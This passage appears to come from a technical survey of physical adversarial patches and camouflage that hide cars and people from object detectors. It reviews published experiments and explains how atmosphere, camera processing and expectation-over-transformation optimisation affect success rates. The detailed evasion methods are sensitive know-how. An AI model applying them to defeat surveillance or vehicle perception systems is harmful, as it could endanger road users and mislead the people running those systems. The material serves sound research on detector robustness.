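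The large patch also stopped working when it was rotated more than 20 degrees within its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked. This is more surprising, because such a rotation loses no pixels and the patch's designers had included rotations in the optimisation. The network must therefore have responded to the orientation of the colours as well as their presence. The small patches tolerated this rotation somewhat better, and one still hid the bottle completely when turned by 60 degrees. Cars nearly always appear upright from street level but can point in any direction when viewed from overhead, so a roof pattern has to work at every heading.

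*Patch Attack Invariance* (2021) also reports a cutoff in effectiveness that depends on how far the patch tilts out of the image plane. It found that optimising over a wider range of rotations raises success across the whole range, so the cutoff depends partly on how the patch is optimised.

### When the person turns as well

Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, tested a digital patch on real pictures of people from different cameras, so the view of the person changed as well as the view of the patch. They optimised the patch by the method of Thys and colleagues and pasted it onto people in one camera's pictures. To transfer it to another camera's pictures, they matched points between the two views and computed the perspective transformation that maps one set of points onto the other.

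One experiment used 252 photographs of 18 people, each taken from seven angles at two distances. YOLOv2 found everyone in the unaltered photographs. The table gives its recall, the percentage of people it found, with the patches in place. One patch was optimised on only the 90-degree reference view, and the other on the 90-degree and 60-degree views.

| View | Patch from one view | Patch from two views |
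|---|---|---|
| 5° | 71% | 65% |
| 30° | 75% | 72% |
| 60° | 92% | 100% |
| 90° (reference) | 39% | 28% |
| 120° | 93% | 96% |
| 150° | 93% | 82% |
| 175° | 83% | 83% |

The patch hid 61 per cent of people in the view it was made for and between 7 and 29 per cent in the others. Foreshortening alone can't explain this pattern, because the patch worked better at 5 degrees than at 60. If 90 degrees is the frontal view, the patch keeps only 9 per cent of its width at 5 degrees and 87 per cent at 60. The transformation treats the scene as flat and relies on points picked by hand, so at extreme angles it may have spread the patch over parts of the body that a real patch would not cover. Adding the 60-degree view to the optimisation also didn't improve the result at that angle. Each success rate is based on at most 36 photographs, and there was no unoptimised patch for comparison.

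The second experiment used Wildtrack, a set of recordings in which seven cameras film the same pedestrians. The patch cut recall by 94 and 78 per cent in the two reference views, and by between 9 and 84 per cent in the other five. In the worst view, the patch lost nearly nine tenths of its efficiency, although Tarchoun and colleagues describe the loss as up to half. Angle is only one of the causes, because distance and crowding also differ between the cameras, and the detector missed most people even without a patch.

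### Several cameras at once

A system with several cameras can compare their views, so a pattern has to work in all of them. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle from each of three cameras 70 per cent of the time. If its success against each camera were independent, it would hide the vehicle from all three at once only 34 per cent of the time. Neighbouring cameras capture similar images, so the pattern tends to succeed or fail against them together, and the real figure would lie between 34 and 70 per cent.

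Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, used three webcams in a row, 70 centimetres apart, to represent the front cameras of a self-driving car. They showed patches on a computer monitor 1, 1.5 and 2 metres away, so the outer cameras viewed them from about 35, 25 and 19 degrees off centre. Their attack made false objects appear instead of hiding real ones, and it succeeded when YOLOv3 labelled the patch as, for example, a car or a stop sign.

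The paper compares its own method of making patches with an earlier one, ShapeShifter, which distorts a flat patch by rotating, shearing and resizing it. The new method places the patch on three-dimensional objects and renders it from three virtual cameras at every step. Seventy-one per cent of its patches fooled at least one camera, against 51 per cent of ShapeShifter's, and it produced 11 per cent more patches that fooled all three.

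A harder test used images of the patches on a billboard turned at random angles. The share of ShapeShifter's "car" patches that fooled all three cameras fell from 37 to 7 per cent, and the share of its "person" patches fell from 48 to 3 per cent. Three cameras across 1.4 metres thus gave limited protection against a patch that faced them, and much more against one that was turned away and had not been designed for rotation. The result does not apply directly to hiding a vehicle, because a patch that imitates a stop sign only has to be recognisable itself, whereas a patch that hides a car also has to suppress whatever else of the car each camera can see.

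### Wrapping a texture around a vehicle

When the viewing angle is unknown, attackers usually use full-coverage camouflage, so that part of the pattern is visible from every side. They start with a mesh, a three-dimensional model of the vehicle made of small flat facets. A UV map assigns each point on the mesh a position in a flat image, called the texture. The attackers then print the texture and stick it onto the real vehicle piece by piece.

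*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to optimise such a texture. For a given camera position, a renderer maps each pixel of the car to a point on the texture. The rendered car is placed on a background from CARLA, a driving simulator, and a detector scores the image. Software traces the score back through the renderer to calculate how each visible point of the texture should change. The hidden side of the car receives no changes from that view. A single texture is optimised to work best on average across 20,000 images from many angles and distances, which makes this a form of expectation over transformation.

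Each point on the car can have only one colour, but the colour that lowers the detector's score can differ between views. A spot on the front door appears near the middle of the car when the camera is at the side, and near its edge when the camera is in front. The detector's response to a colour depends on what surrounds it in the image, so darkening the spot may lower the score in one view and raise it in the other.

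Suppose one view requires a change of +1 at a point on the door and none at a point on the bonnet, while another requires −0.8 on the door and +0.6 on the bonnet. Averaging them gives +0.1 on the door and +0.3 on the bonnet, so the door hardly changes, although both views depend on it. Liang and colleagues instead rank the views, starting with the hardest, where the detector still finds the car best. They then remove from each later view's change any part that repeats or opposes the earlier changes. If the first view is the harder one, the −0.8 is removed and the average becomes +0.5 on the door and +0.3 on the bonnet.

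This favours the harder view but does not remove the conflict. The step slightly weakens the attack in the other view, which gets priority only once it has become the harder of the two. Used alone, the method gave a modest gain, lowering the detector's average precision for the car from 11.8 to 8.6 per cent. A separate correction helped more. Distant views show only scattered points of the texture, so Liang and colleagues copied each change to neighbouring points that the renderer had skipped, which lowered the figure to 3.5 per cent. Using both methods lowered it to 2.2 per cent.

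### Tyres, windows and low views

A full-coverage pattern still leaves the tyres, glass and lights bare. To measure the effect on detection, Liang and colleagues moved a virtual camera around a simulated car at a distance of 10 metres and at several elevation angles. Elevation is the camera's angle above the horizontal, or 90 degrees minus the nadir angle. The table gives average precision for YOLOv3, the detector used in the optimisation, and includes the older method *FCA*.

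| Elevation | Nadir angle | Ordinary paint | *FCA* | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 97.6% | 93.4% | 12.5% |
| 10° | 80° | 99.6% | 64.1% | 2.2% |
| 20° | 70° | 99.8% | 70.2% | 0% |
| 30° | 60° | 96.2% | 39.8% | 0% |
| 45° | 45° | 85.4% | 10.5% | 0% |
| 60° | 30° | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0% |

Both camouflages are weakest at ground level. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which are strong evidence of a car and disappear from view as the camera rises. The column for ordinary paint suggests that YOLOv3's training also contributes. The detector was trained on everyday photographs, few of them taken from above, and at 60 degrees of elevation it detects even an unaltered car poorly. A detector trained on aerial images would not have that weakness, so the zeros in the lower rows may overstate how well the camouflage works.

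Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar trend in the same simulator at distances of 5 to 40 metres. Most camouflages worked well on views of the front, rear and roof, but much less well on low views of the side. They attribute this to the larger uncovered area on the side and to the optimiser's tendency to concentrate the effective parts of the design in compact regions such as the front and rear. To counter this tendency, they blank out random blocks of the texture during optimisation, so that the effect cannot depend on a single region. Without this step, success rates were 6 to 7 percentage points lower.

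A camera at a fixed altitude views a vehicle at a low angle only when the vehicle is far away. The attacker therefore has the fewest pixels to work with when the tyres and windows are most visible.

### Printed tests on vehicles

Few researchers have covered a real car with an adversarial pattern. Liang and colleagues printed their texture for a 1:24 scale model, and Liu and colleagues printed theirs on matte film for a 1:18 model. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) put stickers on another 1:24 model. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a full-size Audi.

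| Test | Vehicle | Views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 1:24 model | Three elevations, all round | Weaker at lower elevations |
| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 model | Various angles and distances | 66–73% success, depending on the group of detectors |
| Lou and colleagues | 1:24 model | 30° and 60° elevation, all round | Average precision falls from 0.91 to 0.28 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Full-size car | 150 samples from various directions and distances | 42–64% success, depending on the detector |

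A scale model reproduces the angles. At the distances Lou and colleagues used, 20 to 50 centimetres, a 1:24 model looks as large as a real car at 5 to 12 metres. The model does not reproduce the effect of the air between a real car and a distant camera.

Of the four groups, only Liang and colleagues report printed results separately by elevation, and the trend matches their simulation. The others average their results over all views. Lou and colleagues themselves warn that a camouflage optimised for its average effect can fail badly at particular angles, and an average over the test photographs would also hide such failures.

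The full-size test is the most realistic. Lyu and colleagues attacked systems that merge images from six cameras around a self-driving car into a single overhead map of its surroundings. They optimised the texture so that the part of this map around the target resembled the map of the same scene without the target. In simulation, the texture cut one detector's average precision from 0.62 to 0.19, while an existing adversarial patch reduced it to 0.60. The comparison favours full coverage, but Lyu and colleagues used the patch as published, without re-optimising it for their car or detector.

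Lyu and colleagues then printed the texture, stuck it on the Audi and photographed the car with a six-camera rig. The camouflage hid the car from the detector used in the optimisation in 50 per cent of cases, and from three other detectors in 42 to 64 per cent. A second printed camouflage, designed for detectors that use a single camera, hid the same car in 29 to 43 per cent of cases. They did not test an unoptimised design, so it is unclear how much of either result comes from the optimisation.

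### Clothing seen from a drone

Clothing adds a difficulty that vehicles don't, because it folds and moves with the body. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage texture for a shirt and trousers to hide people from drones. They rendered a moving human figure in many poses and under lighting estimated from the background, and kept the texture close to military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow.

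Their simulated camera circled the figure completely, but its elevation angle stayed between 2 and 18 degrees. A drone at an altitude of 50 metres sees a person at 18 degrees from a ground distance of about 150 metres, and at 2 degrees from 1.4 kilometres. A closer drone at that altitude looks down more steeply and sees more of the head and shoulders, which the optimisation did not cover. The figure's size varied only by a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to the same factor in range.

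In digital tests, the texture hid people from Faster R-CNN, the detector used in the optimisation, 93 per cent of the time. Without the variation in size, the rate was 59 per cent. Against detectors not used in the optimisation, the rate ranged from 40 per cent for YOLOv3 to 96 per cent for Mask R-CNN and FCOS.

For the physical test, Yan, Liu and colleagues printed the texture on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and used a drone to film one person wearing them in different poses and from different angles and distances. They report that the texture remained effective, but they combine all the frames and give no results by angle. They also count every frame without a detection as a success, even if the detector would have missed the same person in ordinary clothes.

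## Haze, turbulence, motion blur and camera processing

Range and viewing angle determine how many pixels a pattern covers. The air, movement during the exposure and the camera's software affect how much of the pattern's contrast (the difference in brightness or colour between its parts) those pixels record.

Some of these losses affect the whole design equally, while others remove only fine detail. To compare them, it helps to treat the design as a sum of stripes of many widths and directions. If one cycle of stripes measures p metres, the camera records a contrast of about

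C(p) = C₀(p) · H · T(p) · M(p) · S(p)

where C₀ is the contrast on the printed surface and each other factor is the fraction that remains after one loss: H for haze, T for turbulence, M for motion blur, and S for the lens and sensor. Because the factors multiply, stripes that one loss removes completely stay lost, however mild the others are.

A loss of image quality helps the detector's operator only if it weakens the pattern more than it weakens the evidence of a vehicle. Much of that evidence is coarse. A light vehicle 7 metres long on dark asphalt appears as one large block, whereas the whole design on a 2-metre panel must fit into a smaller space.

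### Haze

Haze scatters some of the target's light out of the line of sight and scatters skylight into it. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, use the standard equation for the colour that reaches the camera:

I = J·e^(−βR) + A·(1 − e^(−βR))

J is the colour of the target, A the colour of the sky near the horizon, R the range and β the rate of scattering. The skylight term is the same for every part of the pattern, so it brightens the whole pattern equally. The differences between parts shrink by the factor e^(−βR).

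Visibility, V, is the range at which a black object keeps only 2 per cent of its contrast against the horizon. Since e^(−3.912) is 0.02, β equals 3.912/V, and

H = exp(−3.912·R/V)

At 5 kilometres, 43 per cent of the contrast remains when visibility is 23 kilometres, and 14 per cent when it is 10 kilometres. The formula does not include p, because haze lowers the contrast of coarse and fine detail alike. If two blocks of colour on a car differ by 100 levels out of 255 when seen from nearby, at that distance they differ by 14 levels when visibility is 10 kilometres and by 2 when it is 5 kilometres.

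The pattern disappears when haze reduces its contrast below the sensor's random noise. Software can increase the contrast of a hazy image, but this also amplifies the noise. Large blocks remain detectable at lower contrast because noise partly cancels when a detector combines many pixels. Averaging over a block of 25 pixels reduces the noise to a fifth.

Haze alone favours neither the attacker nor the detector, since it reduces the pattern's contrast and the vehicle's contrast with the road by the same factor. A pattern in muted colours on a white van will disappear before the van's outline does, but a boldly coloured pattern on a vehicle that blends into its background may remain visible after the outline has disappeared.

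The formula assumes equally dense haze along the whole path, which suits a camera near the ground. A camera looking down from altitude loses less contrast because the haze thins with height. In the model that Cheng and colleagues use, the density of dust and moisture falls by a factor of e for every 1,200 metres of altitude, so looking straight down through all of it is equivalent to looking through 1.2 kilometres of ground-level haze. When ground visibility is 10 kilometres, a satellite looking straight down would keep 63 per cent of the contrast, minus a few percentage points for scattering by air molecules. A drone 2.5 kilometres up with a slant range of 5 kilometres would keep about 44 per cent, three times as much as over the same distance along the ground.

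### Turbulence

Warm and cool air bend light by slightly different amounts. When the ground heats the air above it, pockets of warmer and cooler air drift through the line of sight and act as weak, constantly changing lenses. *Deep Learning Techniques for Atmospheric Turbulence Removal* (2024) describes the result as blur, ripple and flickering brightness, which are most noticeable close to the ground in hot places such as roads and deserts.

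In a long exposure, the ripples average into a blur. Its size depends on the Fried parameter, r₀, which is roughly the widest lens that can still resolve finer detail than a smaller one through that air. For a horizontal path through uniform turbulence,

r₀ = (0.159·k²·Cₙ²·R)^(−3/5)

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength and Cₙ² measures the strength of the turbulence. The blur covers a width of about b = λR/r₀ on the target, and the remaining contrast is

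T(p) = exp(−3.44·(b/p)^(5/3))

For green light at a range of 5 kilometres and a Cₙ² of 10⁻¹⁴, a moderate daytime value near the ground, the Fried parameter is 1.6 centimetres and the blur is 18 centimetres wide. In still air, a 10-centimetre lens could separate points 3.4 centimetres apart at this range, so turbulence makes its resolution about five times worse. Stripes with a cycle of 1 metre keep 83 per cent of their contrast, those with a cycle of 20 centimetres keep 6 per cent, and anything much finer disappears.

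Turbulence blur also grows faster than distance. Doubling the distance doubles the width that one pixel covers on the target but triples the width of the blur, because the light crosses more turbulence and a given angular error covers more of the target. A longer lens can compensate for the loss of pixels but not for the added blur.

A very short exposure freezes the ripples, so each frame is sharper but warped. Small blocks of the pattern shift relative to one another, and the shifts differ from frame to frame. Software can combine frames to restore detail, but *DMAT* (2025), which couples such restoration to an object detector, notes that moving objects make this very difficult. Successful restoration would also bring back the adversarial pattern.

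Turbulence near the camera degrades an image more than turbulence near the target, just as tracing paper hides print more when held above the page than when laid on it. Most turbulence is close to the ground, so it affects a camera looking along a hot road far more than a satellite looking down at the same road.

*Impact of Atmospheric Turbulence and Pointing Error on Earth Observation* (Sánchez-de-Miguel, Mercado-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) simulated the satellite case with images of ships at 0.5 metres per pixel. Even very weak turbulence reduced the share of ships that a YOLOv8 detector found from 90 to 61 per cent, but reduced the share that another detector, RetinaNet, found only from 77.1 to 76.8 per cent. Blur that removes a pattern may therefore also stop one detector from finding the target while barely affecting another.

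The drop for YOLOv8 is surprisingly large. For the turbulence profile that Sánchez-de-Miguel and colleagues use, standard imaging theory gives a blur of only a few centimetres on the ground, far less than a pixel. The drop probably reflects the simulator, or that detector's sensitivity to slight distortion, more than the effect of real turbulence on satellite images.

### Motion blur

If the target moves across the image while the shutter is open, each point smears into a line. The length of the smear, measured on the target, is

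b = (v + ωR)·t

where v is the target's speed across the line of sight relative to the camera, ω is the rate at which the camera turns, in radians per second, and t is the exposure time. The two motions add when they shift the image in the same direction.

At 20 metres per second without stabilisation, an exposure of 1/500 second smears the target by 4 centimetres. An exposure of 1/50 second, as a camera might need at dusk, smears it by 40 centimetres, or about 7 pixels at 0.056 metres per pixel. The contrast that remains is

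M(p) = |sin(πb/p) / (πb/p)|

where p is now the length of a cycle along the direction of travel.

Motion blur mixes colours along the direction of motion, so stripes parallel to the motion keep their contrast, while stripes perpendicular to it fade and disappear when the blur is exactly one cycle long. A 7-pixel blur along the rows of a 36-by-36-pixel decal leaves 36 distinct rows, but only about five distinct values in each row. An attacker who expects vehicles to be moving could make the pattern vary mainly perpendicular to the direction of travel, although sideways camera motion can blur that variation too.

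The table compares the remaining contrast for a panel 5 kilometres away. The haze column uses a visibility of 10 kilometres, and the turbulence column uses the moderate value from earlier.

| Length of one cycle | Haze | Turbulence | 4 cm smear | 40 cm smear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 14% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| 1 m | 14% | 83% | 100% | 76% |
| 0.5 m | 14% | 54% | 99% | 23% |
| 0.2 m | 14% | 6% | 94% | 0% |
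| 0.1 m | 14% | 0% | 76% | 0% |

Together, haze, turbulence and the longer smear shrink a difference of 100 levels to 12 for the 2-metre cycle and to less than 2 for the half-metre cycle. The vehicle's overall contrast with the road would still be close to 14 levels. Unlike haze, turbulence and motion blur weaken a detailed pattern much more than they weaken the vehicle's outline.

Stabilisation matters most at long range because the camera's rotation rate ω is multiplied by the range R. A camera that turns by 1 degree per second sweeps across a target 5 kilometres away at 87 metres per second, much faster than vehicles normally drive. A stabilised mount removes most of this rotation. If the mount keeps the camera fixed relative to the ground, a moving vehicle still blurs. If it tracks the vehicle, the vehicle and its pattern stay sharp while the background blurs. Software that aligns the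 frames of a finished video steadies the picture but cannot remove blur within a single exposure.

Satellites pass over the ground at about 7 kilometres per second, so their cameras have to compensate for motion during every exposure. The remaining motion is mainly vibration. Sánchez-de-Miguel and colleagues simulate pointing errors of 5 to 50 microradians, and from the 617-kilometre orbit they use, even the smallest error corresponds to 3 metres on the ground.

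One experiment, in *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), has tested printed patches under real motion blur. To avoid driving real cars fast in a confined space, the researchers put patches on three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors. A YOLOv3 detector's average confidence on the moving toys fell from 0.92 without a patch to 0.11 with one. For a version trained further on overhead images of real cars in a side street, but not on the toys, it fell from 0.95 to 0.23.

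The patches still worked with this amount of blur, but Wang and colleagues do not state how long the smear was. The high scores without a patch suggest it was mild. They also did not test the same toys standing still or with an unoptimised patch, so the experiment does not show how much the blur weakened the effect or how much of the effect came from the patch's design.

### Camera processing

A camera's optics, sensor and processor each change an adversarial pattern, often in ways that depend on how strong a detail already is. Phan and colleagues point out that earlier physical attacks were designed as if the pattern passed through these steps intact.

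Most colour sensors record only one colour at each pixel, with green at half of the pixels and red and blue at a quarter each. Demosaicing estimates the missing values from neighbouring pixels. Red and blue detail is therefore only about half as fine in each direction as the pixel count suggests, and narrow stripes can acquire false colours. This degrades a colourful patch more than the outline of a car, most of which is visible in brightness alone.

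Sharpening does the reverse. A common filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four direct neighbours. An area of uniform colour stays the same, because 5 − 4 is 1. For upright or level stripes that repeat every n pixels, however, the contrast changes by a factor of

3 − 2·cos(2π/n)

In this example, sharpening multiplies the contrast of stripes by 3 if they repeat every four pixels and by 5 if they repeat every two. Cameras usually sharpen less than this, but their processing can still partly reverse the effects of blur on a pattern. It cannot restore stripes whose contrast has fallen to zero, and it also amplifies noise.

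JPEG compression divides an image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each as a sum of coarse and fine components. It then rounds the strength of each component, using larger steps for the fine ones. Suppose the steps are 10 for a coarse component and 50 for a fine one, and both have a strength of 80. The file stores them as 80 and 100. If haze leaves 14 per cent of the contrast, both strengths fall to 11, and the file stores 10 and 0. Haze weakens coarse and fine detail equally, but compression then deletes the fine detail. Noise reduction has a similar effect on faint texture.

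Resizing an image loses detail, as a greater range does. If the software skips pixels instead of averaging them, fine stripes can turn into false coarse ones.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, measured how much the choice of camera matters. They used two cameras and four phones to photograph a person carrying a printed patch next to a person without one. They took 20 pictures of each patch with each device, over four sessions, and ran a YOLOv5 detector on the pictures.

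The detector found the person without a patch about equally well in pictures from every device, but its confidence in the person with the patch varied considerably from device to device. The table shows attack success rates.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thys and colleagues | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
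| Wei and colleagues, without camera model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Wei and colleagues, with camera model | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

The camera model in the last row is a neural network that imitates a camera's processing, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. The optimisation alternates between 20 steps that improve the patch and 20 steps that adjust the settings to weaken it, so the patch has to work under the least favourable processing. Choosing the settings at random instead gave an average success rate of 68 per cent, no better than leaving out the camera model.

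With 20 pictures per device, each picture accounts for 5 percentage points, so small differences between devices mean little. The devices also differ in their lenses and sensors. Still, the comparison with the unpatched person is direct evidence that changing the camera can disrupt a pattern without impairing detection, and that an attacker can prepare for this without knowing which camera will be used.

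In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, applying four sets of simulated camera processing to images with the patch of Thys and colleagues raised the patch's success rate from 20 per cent to between 23 and 38 per cent. Part of the rise came from poorer detection in general, since the rate for random noise also rose, from 7 to between 9 and 15 per cent. These results don't support Wei and colleagues' general conclusion that camera processing inherently weakens attacks.

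Compression also did little to help the defender. JPEG lowered the success rate of the best printed patch only from 96 to 93 per cent and raised that of two weaker versions from about 70 to 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that a JPEG-based defence worked against patches of random pixels but not against optimised ones, which are smoother and so lose less in compression.

### Training for bad weather

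An attacker can try to prepare a patch for bad weather by adding simulated weather to the images used to optimise it. Du, Chen and colleagues tested whether this helps in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They photographed cars in a side street from a height of 40 metres and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They then optimised some patches with random changes of size, rotation and colour, and others with the same changes plus simulated sun, snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves. Woo and Lee later repeated the comparison on the side-street images.

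The table gives the digital results for roof patches. Objectness reduction is the average percentage by which the patch lowers each car's objectness score. A stronger attack produces a higher objectness reduction and a lower mean average precision.

| Test images | Measure | Trained without weather | Trained with weather | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du, side street, clear | Objectness reduction | 71.2% | 60.2% | 29.0% |
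| Du, side street, weather added | Objectness reduction | 61.5% | 55.8% | 30.3% |
| Du, car park, clear | Objectness reduction | 87.8% | 85.6% | 51.3% |
| Du, car park, weather added | Objectness reduction | 76.8% | 69.3% | 29.4% |
| Woo and Lee, side street, clear | Objectness reduction | 72.6% | 53.8% | 29.1% |
| Woo and Lee, side street, clear | Mean average precision | 6.0% | 4.1% | 20.0% |
| Woo and Lee, side street, weather added | Objectness reduction | 64.1% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
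| Woo and Lee, side street, weather added | Mean average precision | 7.1% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Patches trained with weather reduced objectness less than those trained without it, even when the test images contained weather. Both papers conclude that training with weather does not help. Woo and Lee suggest that fog, rain and large changes in brightness pull the optimiser in inconsistent directions, producing a more generic, weaker design.

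By mean average precision, however, Woo and Lee's weather-trained patches were stronger than those trained without weather. This held for the roof patch and for both arrangements of patches on the ground around the car, in clear and weathered images alike. Objectness reduction gave the opposite ranking in all six comparisons.

The two measures can rank patches differently. Suppose every car starts with a score of 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5. A patch that lowers the score to 0.02 for half the cars and to 0.55 for the rest cuts the average score by 68 per cent but hides only half the cars. A patch that lowers every score to 0.42 hides all the cars, although it cuts the average by only 53 per cent. Mean average precision does not directly count hidden cars either, because it also depends on false alarms and on how well the boxes fit.

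The gaps in precision are small, between 0.7 and 5.3 points, and the paper does not report how much the results vary over repeated optimisations. Du and colleagues report that average precision agreed with objectness in their own tests and also favoured training without weather. It is therefore unclear if weather training helps, and Woo and Lee could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same table.

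The simulated weather is not much like real haze. Woo and Lee's fog consists of semi-transparent white circles, followed by a blur. It has no visibility setting and does not depend on range. At 60 metres, real haze with a visibility of 10 kilometres removes about 2 per cent of the contrast, and fog would need a visibility of about 340 metres to remove half. Woo and Lee's darkening step can multiply brightness by any factor between 0 and 1, so some training images are nearly black and provide almost no useful information for the optimiser. Du and colleagues used Automold, a software library written for road scenes.

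These tests are more useful for comparing how much weather weakens the pattern with how much it weakens detection. Without patches, simulated weather lowered the mean average precision of the detector used by Woo and Lee from 56.2 to 34.2 per cent. With the roof patch trained without weather, it rose slightly, from 6.0 to 7.1 per cent. The patch therefore cut mean average precision by 89 per cent in clear images and by 79 per cent in weathered ones.

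Wang and colleagues found the same trend with similar weather effects. The average confidence of their detector without the side-street training fell from 0.83 to 0.63 for cars without a patch and rose from 0.14 to 0.23 for cars with one. Simulated weather therefore weakened the patches somewhat, but it reduced confidence on unpatched cars more, and patched cars remained much harder to detect.

### Tests in real air

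No published experiment appears to have photographed a physical adversarial pattern through kilometres of real haze or turbulence, although suitable equipment is affordable. *Long-range Turbulence Mitigation* (2024) used a consumer camera with a very long zoom to record 1,500 sequences of cars, buildings, text and other subjects from 1 to 13 kilometres away. Its purpose was to develop methods for removing turbulence, and the subjects it describes do not include adversarial patterns.

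In the closest test, Cheng and colleagues modelled haze, lens and sensor blur, and the camera's filters. They photographed 54 printed images at distances from 4 to 40 metres over five days and adjusted the model's 15 parameters to match the photographs. They then used the model to optimise a patch against YOLOv5, printed the patch at 72 by 50 centimetres and photographed people holding it at distances up to 41 metres. The average attack success rate was 65 per cent with the model and 22 per cent without it. Adjusting how the optimiser balanced near and far views raised the rate from 65 to 74 per cent.

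A further test included distances at which the detector began to fail without any patch. The figures are the percentages of people it missed.

| Distance | Optimised patch | Random patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The patch of Cheng and colleagues worked at every range where the detector could still find people, whereas the T-shirt patches of Tan and colleagues stopped working at 8 to 10 metres. The Cheng patch had four times the area, but it also worked at a smaller angular size. At 38 metres, its shorter side spanned 13 milliradians, as much as a 2-metre panel at about 150 metres.

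Haze explains little of the improvement. Over 40 metres, air with a visibility of 10 kilometres removes less than 2 per cent of the contrast, so the haze part of the model was probably correcting for differences in daylight between the five days. The test supports designing a pattern to account for a camera's blur and filters, but it barely tested haze, which in the same air would remove 86 per cent of the contrast at 5 kilometres.

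## How expectation over transformation works

Cheng and colleagues roughly tripled the success rate of their printed patch by simulating a camera's blur and filters during optimisation. This is an elaborate form of expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated viewing conditions. Most of the printed patterns described so far were made with some version of EOT.

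### The objective

Let A(x, p, τ) be the image that results when pattern p appears in scene x under viewing conditions τ. EOT searches for the pattern p that solves

minimise E[J(A(x, p, τ))], subject to ‖p − p₀‖ ≤ ε

J is the attack loss, which falls as the attack gets stronger. One example is the highest objectness score left in the image. E averages the loss over scenes drawn from a set of photographs and viewing conditions drawn from the transformation distribution. The attacker chooses which conditions this distribution includes and how probable each one is. The inequality limits how much the pattern can differ in appearance from p₀, the design it should resemble, such as an ordinary stop sign. The largest permitted difference is ε.

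Optimising for only one view can produce a much worse pattern overall. Suppose a car scores 0.9 at each of ten distances. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.1 at one distance and does nothing at the other nine, so its average is 0.82. Pattern B lowers the score to 0.45 at all ten. An attacker who optimises for that one distance would choose A, but one who uses EOT to minimise the average would choose B, which also keeps the car below a threshold of 0.5 at every distance.

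The limit on appearance often determines whether a robust pattern exists. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider transformation distribution generally requires a larger change to the object. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) replaced the fixed limit with a penalty, c·‖p − p₀‖², and optimised stop signs to fool Faster R-CNN. They printed two versions of a sign designed to be detected as a person. The detector labelled the sign a person in 2 of 15 photographs with c = 0.01, and in 13 with c = 0.005, which permits a more conspicuous pattern. They used a different printer for each version, which may account for some of the difference.

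### One optimisation step

At each step, the software randomly selects a photograph and viewing conditions, such as a street scene, a camera distance of 40 metres, a rotation of 12 degrees and a slightly dark exposure. It then renders the current pattern into the photograph under those conditions, runs the detector on the result and calculates the loss.

It then works out how each texel (a pixel of the printed design) affected the loss. For a fixed view, Athalye and colleagues write the rendered image as

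image = M·p + b

M is a table of weights for how much each texel contributes to each image pixel, and b is the part of the image that the attacker cannot change. If four texels fall evenly within one image pixel, each has a weight of 1/4. If the loss rises by 0.02 per unit of brightness added to that pixel, it rises by 0.005 per unit added to one of the four texels. Texels that the camera cannot see have a weight of zero.

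The software repeats this for a batch of other random views and averages the gradients. The average of the gradients over all views equals the gradient of the average loss, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of how to change the pattern. With 64 independent views, the random error is an eighth of that from a single view. The optimiser moves every texel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls any texel beyond the appearance limit back to it, and draws a new batch.

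Thys and colleagues point out that every operation between the pattern and the loss must let the gradient pass back. Some parts of a detector do not. Faster R-CNN proposes many regions that might contain an object, discards redundant ones and classifies the rest. Discarding a region is an all-or-nothing choice, so it provides no gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore run the selection first, then treat the surviving regions as fixed for that optimisation step. They average the loss over these regions because recognising the sign in any one of them is enough to detect it.

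The choice of loss also matters when an image contains many targets. Thys and colleagues minimise the highest objectness score in each image, so only the most detectable person affects the gradient. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), which describes patches for hiding aircraft, instead uses the mean score of all detected objects, so every aircraft the detector still finds contributes to the next change to the patch.

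### Simulating the view and the print

Athalye and colleagues sampled from the following ranges for their 3D-printed objects. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the camera distance has no stated unit.

| Transformation | What it represents | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance | Range to the object | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | Viewing angle and orientation | Any |
| Sideways shift | Object off centre | −0.05 to 0.05 |
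| Background | Surroundings | Colour values from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, multiplied | Exposure and strength of light | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Brightness, added | Stray light | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | Ink errors and tinted light | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Each colour channel, added | Ink errors and tinted light | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Noise | Sensor noise | Standard deviation up to 0.1 |

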